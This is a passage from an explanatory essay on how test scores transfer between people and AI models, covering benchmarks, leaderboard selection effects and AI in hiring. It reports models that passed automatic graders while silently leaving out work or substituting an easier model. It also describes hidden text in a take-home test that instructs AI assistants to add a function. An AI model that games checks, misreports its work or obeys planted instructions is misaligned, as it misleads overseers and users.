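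For the coding problems, OpenAI reported a figure called pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is correct. Its reason was that candidates can see the tests their code has to pass, so someone using a model could run all 128 programs and submit only one that works. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@128 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹²⁸.

A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts would score 72% on pass@128, and one that succeeds on 5% would score 99.9%. A human candidate can also run the tests, but nobody can write 128 programs in an hour. A high pass@128 score is good evidence that a person with the model and a reliable set of tests can solve the problem, but much weaker evidence that the model understands the problem as well as a candidate who solves it once.

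Newer models soon did well without the extra attempts. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, reports that o3-mini scored 92% on the coding problems when each attempt was counted separately. In both cards, OpenAI cautions that the questions cover tasks of about an hour, whereas real research projects take a month to more than a year. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do longer work.

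When OpenAI hires people, it similarly uses an hour of interviewing to predict a year of work, but it has more evidence about people than about models. Most candidates who reach an interview have finished a degree or held a job, so the interviewer can assume they are able to work on a project for months and use ordinary programming tools. Candidates seldom lack these abilities, so interview questions don't need to test them.

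The o3-mini card also shows what can happen when a model lacks them. OpenAI gave its models tasks from its own employees' pull requests and graded the results with hidden tests, much as SWE-bench does. o3-mini scored 92% on the interview problems but 0% on the pull requests. OpenAI suspected that the model followed instructions poorly and had trouble calling its tools correctly. It often tried to use a command-line tool that didn't exist, despite repeated corrections.

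The 0% may therefore be weak evidence of whether o3-mini could have written the code. On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini scored 39% in one harness, and a slightly different version of it scored 61% in another with better tools. But an engineer who did very well in the interview and then never managed to use the company's tools would be very unusual, and no interviewer would think to test for this.

OpenAI has since turned to longer tasks. Its *GPT-5.2-Codex system card* (December 2025) lists 30 tasks from MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions, and ten from PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce the results of AI research papers. In the o1 tests, models normally had 24 hours for each MLE-bench competition. This is much closer to real research than a one-hour interview question, but still well short of a month.

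### The argument over professional exams

People had already argued about the same problem in licensing exams. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it emphasized the model's exam results, including a reported 90th-percentile score on the bar exam. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that such results reveal very little about how a model would handle the problems professionals face.

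Narayanan and Kapoor's case rested partly on contamination, but their other arguments would hold even if no exam question had leaked. A language model has read so much that it has inevitably seen similar questions, so it can get by with shallower reasoning than a person needs. Bar exam questions also resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so practice on some can raise a model's score on others without making the model more useful. The exams also give too much weight to subject knowledge, which language models are particularly good at, and too little to practical skills. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for people lack construct validity when given to bots.

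Exam rules don't solve this, because they guard against the ways people cheat. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* points out that examiners disqualify anyone who saw the exam paper the night before, whatever their score. Banning notes makes a person's score better evidence of understanding, but it does little to improve the evidence from a model that has memorized much of what the notes would contain.

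The argument was a good reason not to treat GPT-4's bar result like a lawyer's. It showed that the exam couldn't establish whether GPT-4 had a lawyer's deeper skills, but not that GPT-4 lacked them. Narayanan and Kapoor went further and called it far-fetched that ChatGPT could replace professionals, a judgment that needed other evidence. They recommended measuring how well models do real professional tasks and studying professionals who use AI in their jobs.

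In August 2026, their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reported in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that leading agents performed poorly on open-ended research. The article leaves open whether this weakness will hold back AI that improves itself. The finding is better evidence about research ability than an exam could give, because it comes from agents attempting research.

### How the time limit changes the ranking

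*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared people and AI agents on seven research engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip and training a small language model to answer questions. Each test taker got a starting solution, a machine with one to six Nvidia H100 chips, and a way to score their progress. The researchers, mostly at METR, collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. The experts scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%.

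With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Changing the time limit from two hours to eight can therefore reverse the ranking of the same people and agents. The agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old models, so the scores themselves are of historical interest.

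The order reversed because the experts gained more from extra time. The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these scored close to zero, but a few were very good, so an agent could do well early by trying many solutions. The experts probably spent much of the first two hours understanding the problem, as Hume's candidates did, and benefited from this later.

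The 32-hour budget, however, consisted of four experts working eight hours each, with only the best result counted. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of four will average about one standard deviation above the typical expert. The agents' figures also came from the best of several runs. The two-to-one lead therefore reflects what a company would get by hiring four experts and keeping the best result, which may differ from what one expert would achieve in four days.

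RE-Bench also includes a task whose relative difficulty differs between people and models. The task was to speed up a graphics-chip program, and both models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts, although the experts were ahead overall with eight hours. The models' many attempts may partly explain this, but a single overall score would not have shown that the agents were already better at one kind of work and worse at others.

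Wijk and colleagues designed the comparison to support the cautious conclusion that agents probably can't automate experts' work if they do much worse than the experts with the same resources. An equal score wouldn't show that agents can automate this work, because the tasks are smaller than real research engineering and have clearer goals and faster feedback.

An hour of a model's work usually costs much less than an hour of an expert's, so giving both the same time does not make their costs equal. METR (2026) has since proposed comparing them by money, using the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people produce more improvement than an agent for the same amount. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the calculation includes the cost of computing power for experiments as well as the cost of the model or the person. METR tried it on a public contest to train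 a small language model quickly, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. At that rate, $10,000 buys a gain of about 4%, so an agent with the same budget is the better buy only if it achieves a larger gain.

### Eight days on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun contest and considers it a useful comparison because the work resembles real AI research and the contest has a public history of human progress. Some of its ideas have also spread beyond the contest. Large models such as Kimi K2 use Muon, a training method that one contributor submitted.

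In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which describes a much longer test on another version of the contest. The goal in this version is to train a small model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The test included 153 runs by 18 models, some lasting more than eight days. The agents started from a program that needs 3,290 steps, had no internet access, and could claim a record only if eight training runs together passed a statistical test. The best human result was 2,600 steps.

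The table gives six of the models' results, taken from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The last column is the share of the distance from 3,290 to 2,600 that each model covered.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days of work | Share of human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
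| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 27% |

Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day. In RE-Bench, the agents had lost their lead over people by the eight-hour mark. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the best agents can now keep making progress for days rather than hours.

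The order of the models also changed over time. After 24 hours, Sonnet 5 was 60 steps ahead of Opus 4.8, but it finished 87 steps behind. Sol Pro was also 60 steps ahead of Sol after 24 hours, but it finished 16 steps behind. Neither early lead is reliable, because two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps at that point. The final comparisons are also uneven, because Opus 4.8 worked a day longer than Sonnet 5, and Sol worked almost twice as long as Sol Pro.

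No model matched the human result of 2,600, but the people and the models did not have equal time. The human result also comes from an open leaderboard, where contributors can build on one another's work, while each agent had to start again from the basic program. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), published in May, agents could see the public entries, and Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline at the time of 2,990. Whether models beat people at this task therefore depended on what the models could read as well as how long they had.

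The long runs also tested how well models ran experiments, which a short puzzle would have missed. According to Prime Intellect, this was the main difference between the models, since almost all of them found similar ideas, none fundamentally new. A puzzle that asked only for the right idea might have given many of them the same score. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one noisy result, or took their own crashes as proof that it didn't work. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed.

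### Uneven abilities at work

The differences between tasks are also large in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that from August to mid-October, the company's coding agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports the results by task length. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That is a difference of 11 percentage points, compared with 54 points between the two kinds of work. A buyer who knew only how long a task the agents could handle could not judge well whether to trust them with a particular job.

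These estimates don't prove that the agents' strengths differ from people's. Engineers may also find serving code harder than watching a training run, and OpenAI gives no human success rates for comparison. The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate. The true gap would be larger if they gave the agents only the easiest serving tasks, and smaller if they kept those for themselves. OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may account for some of the improvement since March, when the success rate on tasks of two to four hours was 23%.

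Still, writing serving code has much in common with performance engineering, and Claude had caught up with the best applicants on Anthropic's test a year earlier. OpenAI's agents use different models, but a 25% success rate would be surprising if a top score on such a test meant the same thing for a model as for an engineer.

METR has found a similar gap between models' performance on tasks that a computer can check and on tasks that require judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's estimates of what models can do, using new tasks that include more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks, but that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations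 useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely cause is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and gets rewards for success, is easiest to use when a program can check the answer. Programs usually grade coding tests and benchmarks too. So if a person and a model get the same score on such a test, the person is probably better at the parts of the job that no program can grade, though a particular model could be an exception.

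### When the test is the work

Measurement invariance doesn't matter if the test is the work that someone wants done. If a company needs one program to run faster, and a model halves the running time without changing the results, the company has what it needs, whether or not the model reasons like an engineer or can debug anything else. Similarly, the models that beat all nine experts in RE-Bench produced faster code, whatever their weaknesses at other tasks.

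This reply is strong only if the grader checks everything the company needs. In the o1 and o3-mini tests, models sometimes got past the automatic grader on tasks such as setting up a server for the language model Mistral 7B. When OpenAI's staff read the records of those attempts, they found that the models had left out major parts of the work without saying so. In several cases, a model had installed an easier language model instead. OpenAI did not count these attempts as successes, but someone who looked only at the grader's result would have.

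The reply also applies to future tasks of the same kind. If a company gives a model 50 tasks chosen at random from its own backlog, and engineers confirm that it completes 40, the model's long-run success rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The company can use that estimate without a theory of general ability, as long as the model, tools and time limit stay the same and new tasks resemble the old ones.

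| Use of a score | Does direct evidence cover it? |
|---|---|
| Keeping work that the model has already done | Yes, if someone has checked everything that matters |
| Giving the model more tasks of the same kind | Yes, if the tested tasks are a fair sample |
| Choosing a model for a different kind of work | No |
| Predicting a month's work from an hour's | No |
| Deciding whether a model can replace an engineer | Only if the test covers the engineer's whole job |

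Employers can seldom rely on such direct evidence when they hire people. They could pay a contractor to speed up one program and judge only the result, but a permanent engineer will face problems that nobody can list in advance, so the employer has to infer a broader ability from a few hours of work. A company can often avoid that inference with a model, because it can use the model for one kind of task and keep an engineer for the rest. Once it expects the model to do everything the engineer did, it has to make the same inference.

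## Scores in use: leaderboards, contests and hiring since AI coding tools

A company that can't test AI models on its own work often relies on a public leaderboard. One of the best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The requests cover many subjects besides programming. AI developers care enough about the results to pay Arena for private evaluations. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

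Arena turns votes into scores much as chess federations rate players. If one model leads another by *d* points, voters should prefer it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

so a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes. The leading models are close together. In March 2026, according to Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, the top model won 58% of its votes against the model in 20th place, which corresponds to a lead of only about 56 points.

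### Testing many variants and publishing one

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some developers test several variants of a model under anonymous labels and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants ahead of its Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten. The researchers acknowledge that some of them worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena.

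Even if all 27 variants are equally good, the highest score will probably be too high. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the probability that all *n* errors stay below *x* standard errors is Φ(*x*)ⁿ, where Φ(*x*) is the probability for a single error. For 27 variants, the highest error then averages 2.0 standard errors.

After *n* votes against equally good opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of 50/√*n* percentage points. Near an even match, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven points of score, so the standard error of the score is roughly 350/√*n*.

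| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish only the better of two scores still benefits from the noise.

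The operators also object to a simulation in which testing 10 or 20 variants raised the best score by 50 to 100 points. Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the variants' scores, so the simulation can't show how large the effect is on Arena. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. An 11-point gain is still a fifth of the distance between first and 20th place.

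LMArena adds that the inflation from luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If luck puts the best of 27 variants 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 1,000 should cut the excess to 11 points, and about two would remain after 10,000 votes in total. The score is therefore least reliable just after a release, when it probably attracts the most attention.

Variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead can be real. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each measured score has a standard error of 10, the highest scorer of 27 will be about 28 points above the average variant, with 14 points from quality and 14 from luck. LMArena argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model, but Arena identifies the variant that voters like best, which may not be the one that does the most useful work.

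A leaderboard entry can also be a different model from the one people can download, as happened with Llama 4. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version. Fresh votes can't correct such a mismatch, because they only make the customized model's score more precise. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reports.

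The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that any developer could test variants and that it had published its policy in March 2024. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew they could run them. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address the unpublished scores, which would have helped people judge how well each developer was doing.

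As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allowed each developer several private variants, but marked a score as preliminary until the model had received enough votes after its release. This removes much of the luck from the final score. Arena had not adopted two of Singh and colleagues' stronger proposals, which were to publish every private score and to set a firm limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

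Hays and colleagues prove that developers can gain from chance even without private testing, by openly entering near-identical copies of a model, because each copy is another chance at a high score. They propose that each developer rank its own entries. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the entries involved get the lowest of their scores, so a copy that scores high by chance gains almost nothing.

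On a fixed benchmark such as SWE-bench, variants tend to fail the same tasks, so picking the best of 27 raises the score less than it would if the variants were independent. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related variants need the same statistical allowance as 5 to 19 independent ones. That would reduce the expected gain to very roughly 1.2 to 1.8 standard errors.

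Luck inflates the leader's score even when every developer enters only one model, as in the earlier example of 20 equally good models. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that luck inflated the top SWE-bench Verified score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

Job candidates get a similar advantage by applying to many companies, since each employer sees only its own interview. Suppose equally many programmers are strong and weak, and that strong ones pass an interview half the time and weak ones a tenth of the time. If everyone applies once, 83% of those who pass are strong. If everyone keeps applying until they pass, strong programmers need two interviews on average and weak ones need ten. Everyone eventually passes, so only half of those who pass are strong. The interview is as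 accurate as before, but weak candidates now account for five-sixths of the interviews.

When an employer allows a retake and keeps the better score, scores rise by an average of 0.56 standard errors even if practice doesn't help. The employer can count attempts at its own test, and Arena can count each developer's variants, but neither employers nor customers can easily count attempts made elsewhere.

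### A hiring contest full of coding agents

In 2026 OpenAI ran a contest called Parameter Golf, partly to find people to hire. Entrants had at most ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train a small language model, and the model and its training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes. The score was the number of bits per byte the model needed to encode text it had not seen, so lower was better. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* reported that top performers might get job interviews and that OpenAI planned to hire a small group of junior researchers.

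OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that more than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions to the contest in eight weeks, and that the vast majority mentioned using coding agents. Agents let people set up experiments faster and try ideas that might otherwise have taken too long. They also made it easy to copy the leading entry and change something small. OpenAI found that this was often useful, because good ideas spread and other people refined them.

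When entrants can build on each other's published programs, a score is hard to attribute to one entrant. Runpod's *OpenAI Parameter Golf* reports that the best score improved from 1.2244 to 1.1228 within five days and finished at 1.0565, so about 60% of the total improvement came in the first five days. Runpod supplied the contest's computing power and so has an interest in its reputation. Someone who joined later could start from the best published program, lower its score by 0.001, and rank above the person who had the idea behind most of the improvement. To judge an entrant's contribution, a reviewer has to compare the program with the ones it came from.

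When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. Copying can quickly turn one exploit into ten without anyone intending to cheat, and ten were enough to fill the top ten places in the earlier example of a contest with 1,000 entrants.

OpenAI received hundreds of submissions on some days, too many for its staff to inspect. It built an AI reviewer that flagged suspicious entries for a person to check, and OpenAI itself reproduced every result on the main leaderboard. It doesn't report how many invalid entries the AI reviewer missed. OpenAI also ran a separate track for unusual approaches. The judges there cared more about technical interest than the score, and their three favorites were not necessarily the three highest scorers.

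OpenAI calls the contest a useful way to find talent, but it has not said how many entrants it hired or how those hires performed.

A public score can mislead the entrants as well. Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests, typically shows a public ranking based on part of the test data and decides the final ranking on the rest. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports its author's own results in one such contest. The best final score, 0.860, came from a model that scored only 0.844 on the public ranking, while the entry with the best public score, 0.856, finished among the worst. Holding back data protects the final ranking, but entrants who use the public ranking to decide what to submit can still choose poorly.

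### Why Wintermute closed its leaderboard

Wintermute, a cryptocurrency trading firm, made the opposite choice from OpenAI and closed its contest, the Alpha Challenge. The problems were based on real blockchain incidents, and Wintermute hired some of the strongest performers. *Why the arena closes* (2026), published by the firm, explains that by late 2025 AI models could solve hard problems and could keep trying until an answer worked. They had also learned from a growing public record of the incidents behind the problems. A high place could now reflect a person's judgment, a model's memory or an automated search, and Wintermute could no longer tell which.

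The firm still publishes new practice problems, but without a ranking, prizes or a deadline. People can learn from them and have less reason to let a model do all the work.

Two differences between the contests may explain the decisions. Somebody may have published the answer to a problem based on a past incident, whereas nobody knew the best possible score in Parameter Golf. OpenAI also had the staff and software to check what entrants had done. An open-ended task rules out a memorized answer, but an agent can still search for a solution on an entrant's behalf, and Wintermute's doubt about who deserves the credit applies to both contests.

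### How common secret AI use is in interviews

Many of the high figures for cheating in interviews come from companies that sell ways to detect or prevent it. *State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026* (Vijayvergiya, 2026) reports that Fabric, which sells automated interviews, flagged 38.5% of 19,368 interviews for cheating. The rate was 48% for technical jobs and 12% for sales.

According to Fabric, a flag means only that the software put the probability of cheating above 40%. If its probabilities are accurate, the share of flagged candidates who cheated could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, or about 15% to 38.5% of all interviews. The software would also have missed some cheaters.

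In Fabric's data, 61% of the candidates flagged for cheating scored above the pass mark. SocialTalent's *Fabric’s Cheating Data Argues Against the Interview It Sells* takes this as a sign that the interview gave too much credit for fluent, generic answers. If so, catching more cheaters would not fix the problem, because honest candidates could pass with the same kind of answer.

Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) reports that the Institute of Student Employers, which is not a vendor, found that 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct in recruitment, including unauthorized AI use. That is a share of employers, not candidates. If each employer saw 1,000 candidates and noticed cheating by one in 400 on average, about 92% of employers would have noticed at least one case.

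*Tech hiring* (Orosz, 2025) provides better evidence about individual cases. Herval Freire, head of engineering at maestro.dev, a start-up in which Orosz has invested, gave a take-home test to about 20 candidates. Freire allowed AI if candidates said where they had used it. The instructions contained a line of white text, invisible to most readers, telling any AI assistant to add an extra function to the program. Only four candidates finished, and all four programs contained the function. Three said they had not used AI, and the fourth admitted using it only to tidy the documentation.

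An honest candidate would have almost no reason to write that function, so its presence is much stronger evidence of AI use than a suspicious pause in an interview. But with only four people, the true rate among those who finish such tests could be as low as 40%. The trick will also stop working once candidates learn to look for hidden text. At another company Orosz describes, interviewers flagged five of 50 applicants as almost certainly using AI. Both reports date from spring 2025, so they are weak evidence of the current rate.

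### What employers have changed

Employers haven't settled on a response to AI coding tools. *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?* (Rumage, 2026) describes technology companies as divided over AI in coding tests. *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration* (Demir, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by CoderPad, a vendor of interview software, in which 34% of hiring leaders said they did not allow it. *The Pulse #146* (Orosz, 2025) drew on input from 63 engineers and found that large technology companies were asking harder questions, while start-ups were dropping algorithm puzzles and take-home tests. The table compares four other responses.

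| Response | What it restores | What the result may reflect instead |
|---|---|---|
| Interview in person | Confidence about who is answering and with what help | Calm in front of an audience; freedom to travel |
| Interview with AI allowed | Equal conditions, with tools like those at work | The strength of the model; practice with one tool |
| Questions about the candidate's own solution | A link between the code and the person | Fluency in explaining code |
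| Paid trial | A view of real work with colleagues | A good first week; freedom to take a week off |

In-person interviews were returning by 2024, when Deloitte brought them back in the UK for graduates and apprentices (Fortune, 2024). One company in Orosz's account, which normally hires remotely, was considering in-person interviews after dismissing an engineer within two weeks. The engineer had lied about past experience and used three AI tools to pass the interview. The company expected to pay $1,500 to $2,000 per candidate for travel and accommodation. If one finalist in ten secretly relies on AI, it would spend $15,000 to $20,000 to catch each one. That may still be cheaper than hiring the wrong senior engineer, but it gives the company a reason to prefer candidates who live nearby.

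The alternative is to allow AI. Demir argues that if engineers will use AI at work, employers should test how well they check its code, debug failures and take responsibility for the result. The trading firm Jane Street gives a similar reason in *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)* (November 2026), saying that most of its engineers now use language models every day.

Allowing AI in a hiring test removes the advantage of using it secretly, but this helps only if the task still requires something from the candidate. Anthropic, which allows AI in its take-home test for performance engineers, has had to replace that test twice as Claude improved. An employer could instead give candidates a program with a subtle fault that models tend to miss, but it would have to find a new fault whenever the models improved.

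Questions about a candidate's own solution are the easiest of the four to add. Freire asked one candidate to change the color of a button in a program of only two files, and the candidate could not find the button. Someone who had written the program could have made the change quickly. The method is weaker in a video interview, where candidates may also get their explanations from an AI tool.

Freire sometimes asked suspected candidates about their hobbies, and several who had spoken fluently about programming froze. Tech Times UK describes a recruiter who listens for delays, filler phrases and unnatural language. Nervous people and those speaking a second language can show these signs too. Suppose 10% of candidates secretly use AI, and the signs appear in 80% of them and 15% of honest candidates. An employer that rejected everyone with the signs would reject 21.5% of candidates, and nearly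 two-thirds of those rejected would be honest.

Orosz found that companies that hire through paid trial weeks seemed unaffected by AI tools. A trial comes closest to the job. Freire doubts that it is enough, because someone might use AI to produce passable code for a week or a month and then meet a problem the AI can't solve. People with jobs or children may also be unable to spare a week. A company can try out only a few candidates, so it still needs a cheaper test to choose them.

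### What employers lose when a signal becomes cheap

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) gives the clearest estimate of the damage, based on cover letters for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid a price and write a short proposal. The data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job.

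Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, writing a proposal that was one standard deviation better improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. The quality of the proposal also predicted whether the worker would finish the job. This fits Spence's account of signaling, since writing a good proposal took effort that able workers were more willing to make. After AI tools spread, employers gave much less weight to the proposals, which no longer predicted who would finish.

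Comparing hiring in the two periods would not isolate the effect of this change, because the average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and AI may have changed how well people worked and which jobs employers posted. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated removing the proposals while keeping everything else the same. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

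In the simulation, employers as a group ended up slightly better off, by less than 1%, because paying 5% lower wages more than made up for getting less able workers. Workers were 4% worse off. These figures depend on the model, which estimates ability from workers' bids and effort, and they describe a complete loss of the signal.

Another study of the same platform, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), found that employers turned to workers' past jobs on the site, which are harder to fake. It found no effect on wages or the overall rate of matching, but it covers only six months, and the overall rate could stay the same while different people got the jobs. Galdin and Silbert's results also suggest that a worker's record is a poor substitute, because visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

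These results apply only partly to work samples. A cover letter is useful mainly because it takes effort to write, whereas a work sample also shows some of the candidate's work. If a candidate uses AI to write a program and would use the same AI on the job, the program is still some evidence of what the employer would get. The employer can also ask about the program or watch the candidate change it.

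Freelancers on Freelancer.com compete on price for jobs worth $30 to $250, so employers there pay less when they can no longer recognize the best workers. A company that pays all its new engineers about the same salary gets no such discount, and a poor hire may stay for years. It could therefore lose more than employers on Freelancer.com, even if AI weakens work samples less than cover letters.

### Why trends seldom reveal a cause

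CodeSignal, a vendor of coding tests, reported that the share of supervised tests it flagged for suspected cheating rose from 16% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *AI Hiring's Integrity Crisis* (2026). Cheating may well have increased, but a change in the detector could produce the same figures. Suppose 20% of candidates cheated in both years. If the detector caught 60% of cheaters in the first year and wrongly flagged 5% of honest candidates, it would flag 16% of all candidates. If the company then made it more sensitive, so that it caught 95% of cheaters and wrongly flagged 20% of honest candidates, it would flag 35%.

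Employers' experience is just as hard to interpret. A company that switches to in-person interviews and then hires better engineers may have attracted different applicants, or more applicants because other companies were hiring less. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by entering identical models on Arena, so quality could not explain the difference in their scores. Employers can't interview two identical people, but they could randomly assign applicants to interviews with or without AI and compare the performance of those they hired.

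If engineers hired through one interview format performed 0.2 standard deviations better on average than those hired through another, a company would need nearly 400 hires from each format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could hire that many over a few years, but by then both the AI tools and the interviews would probably have changed.
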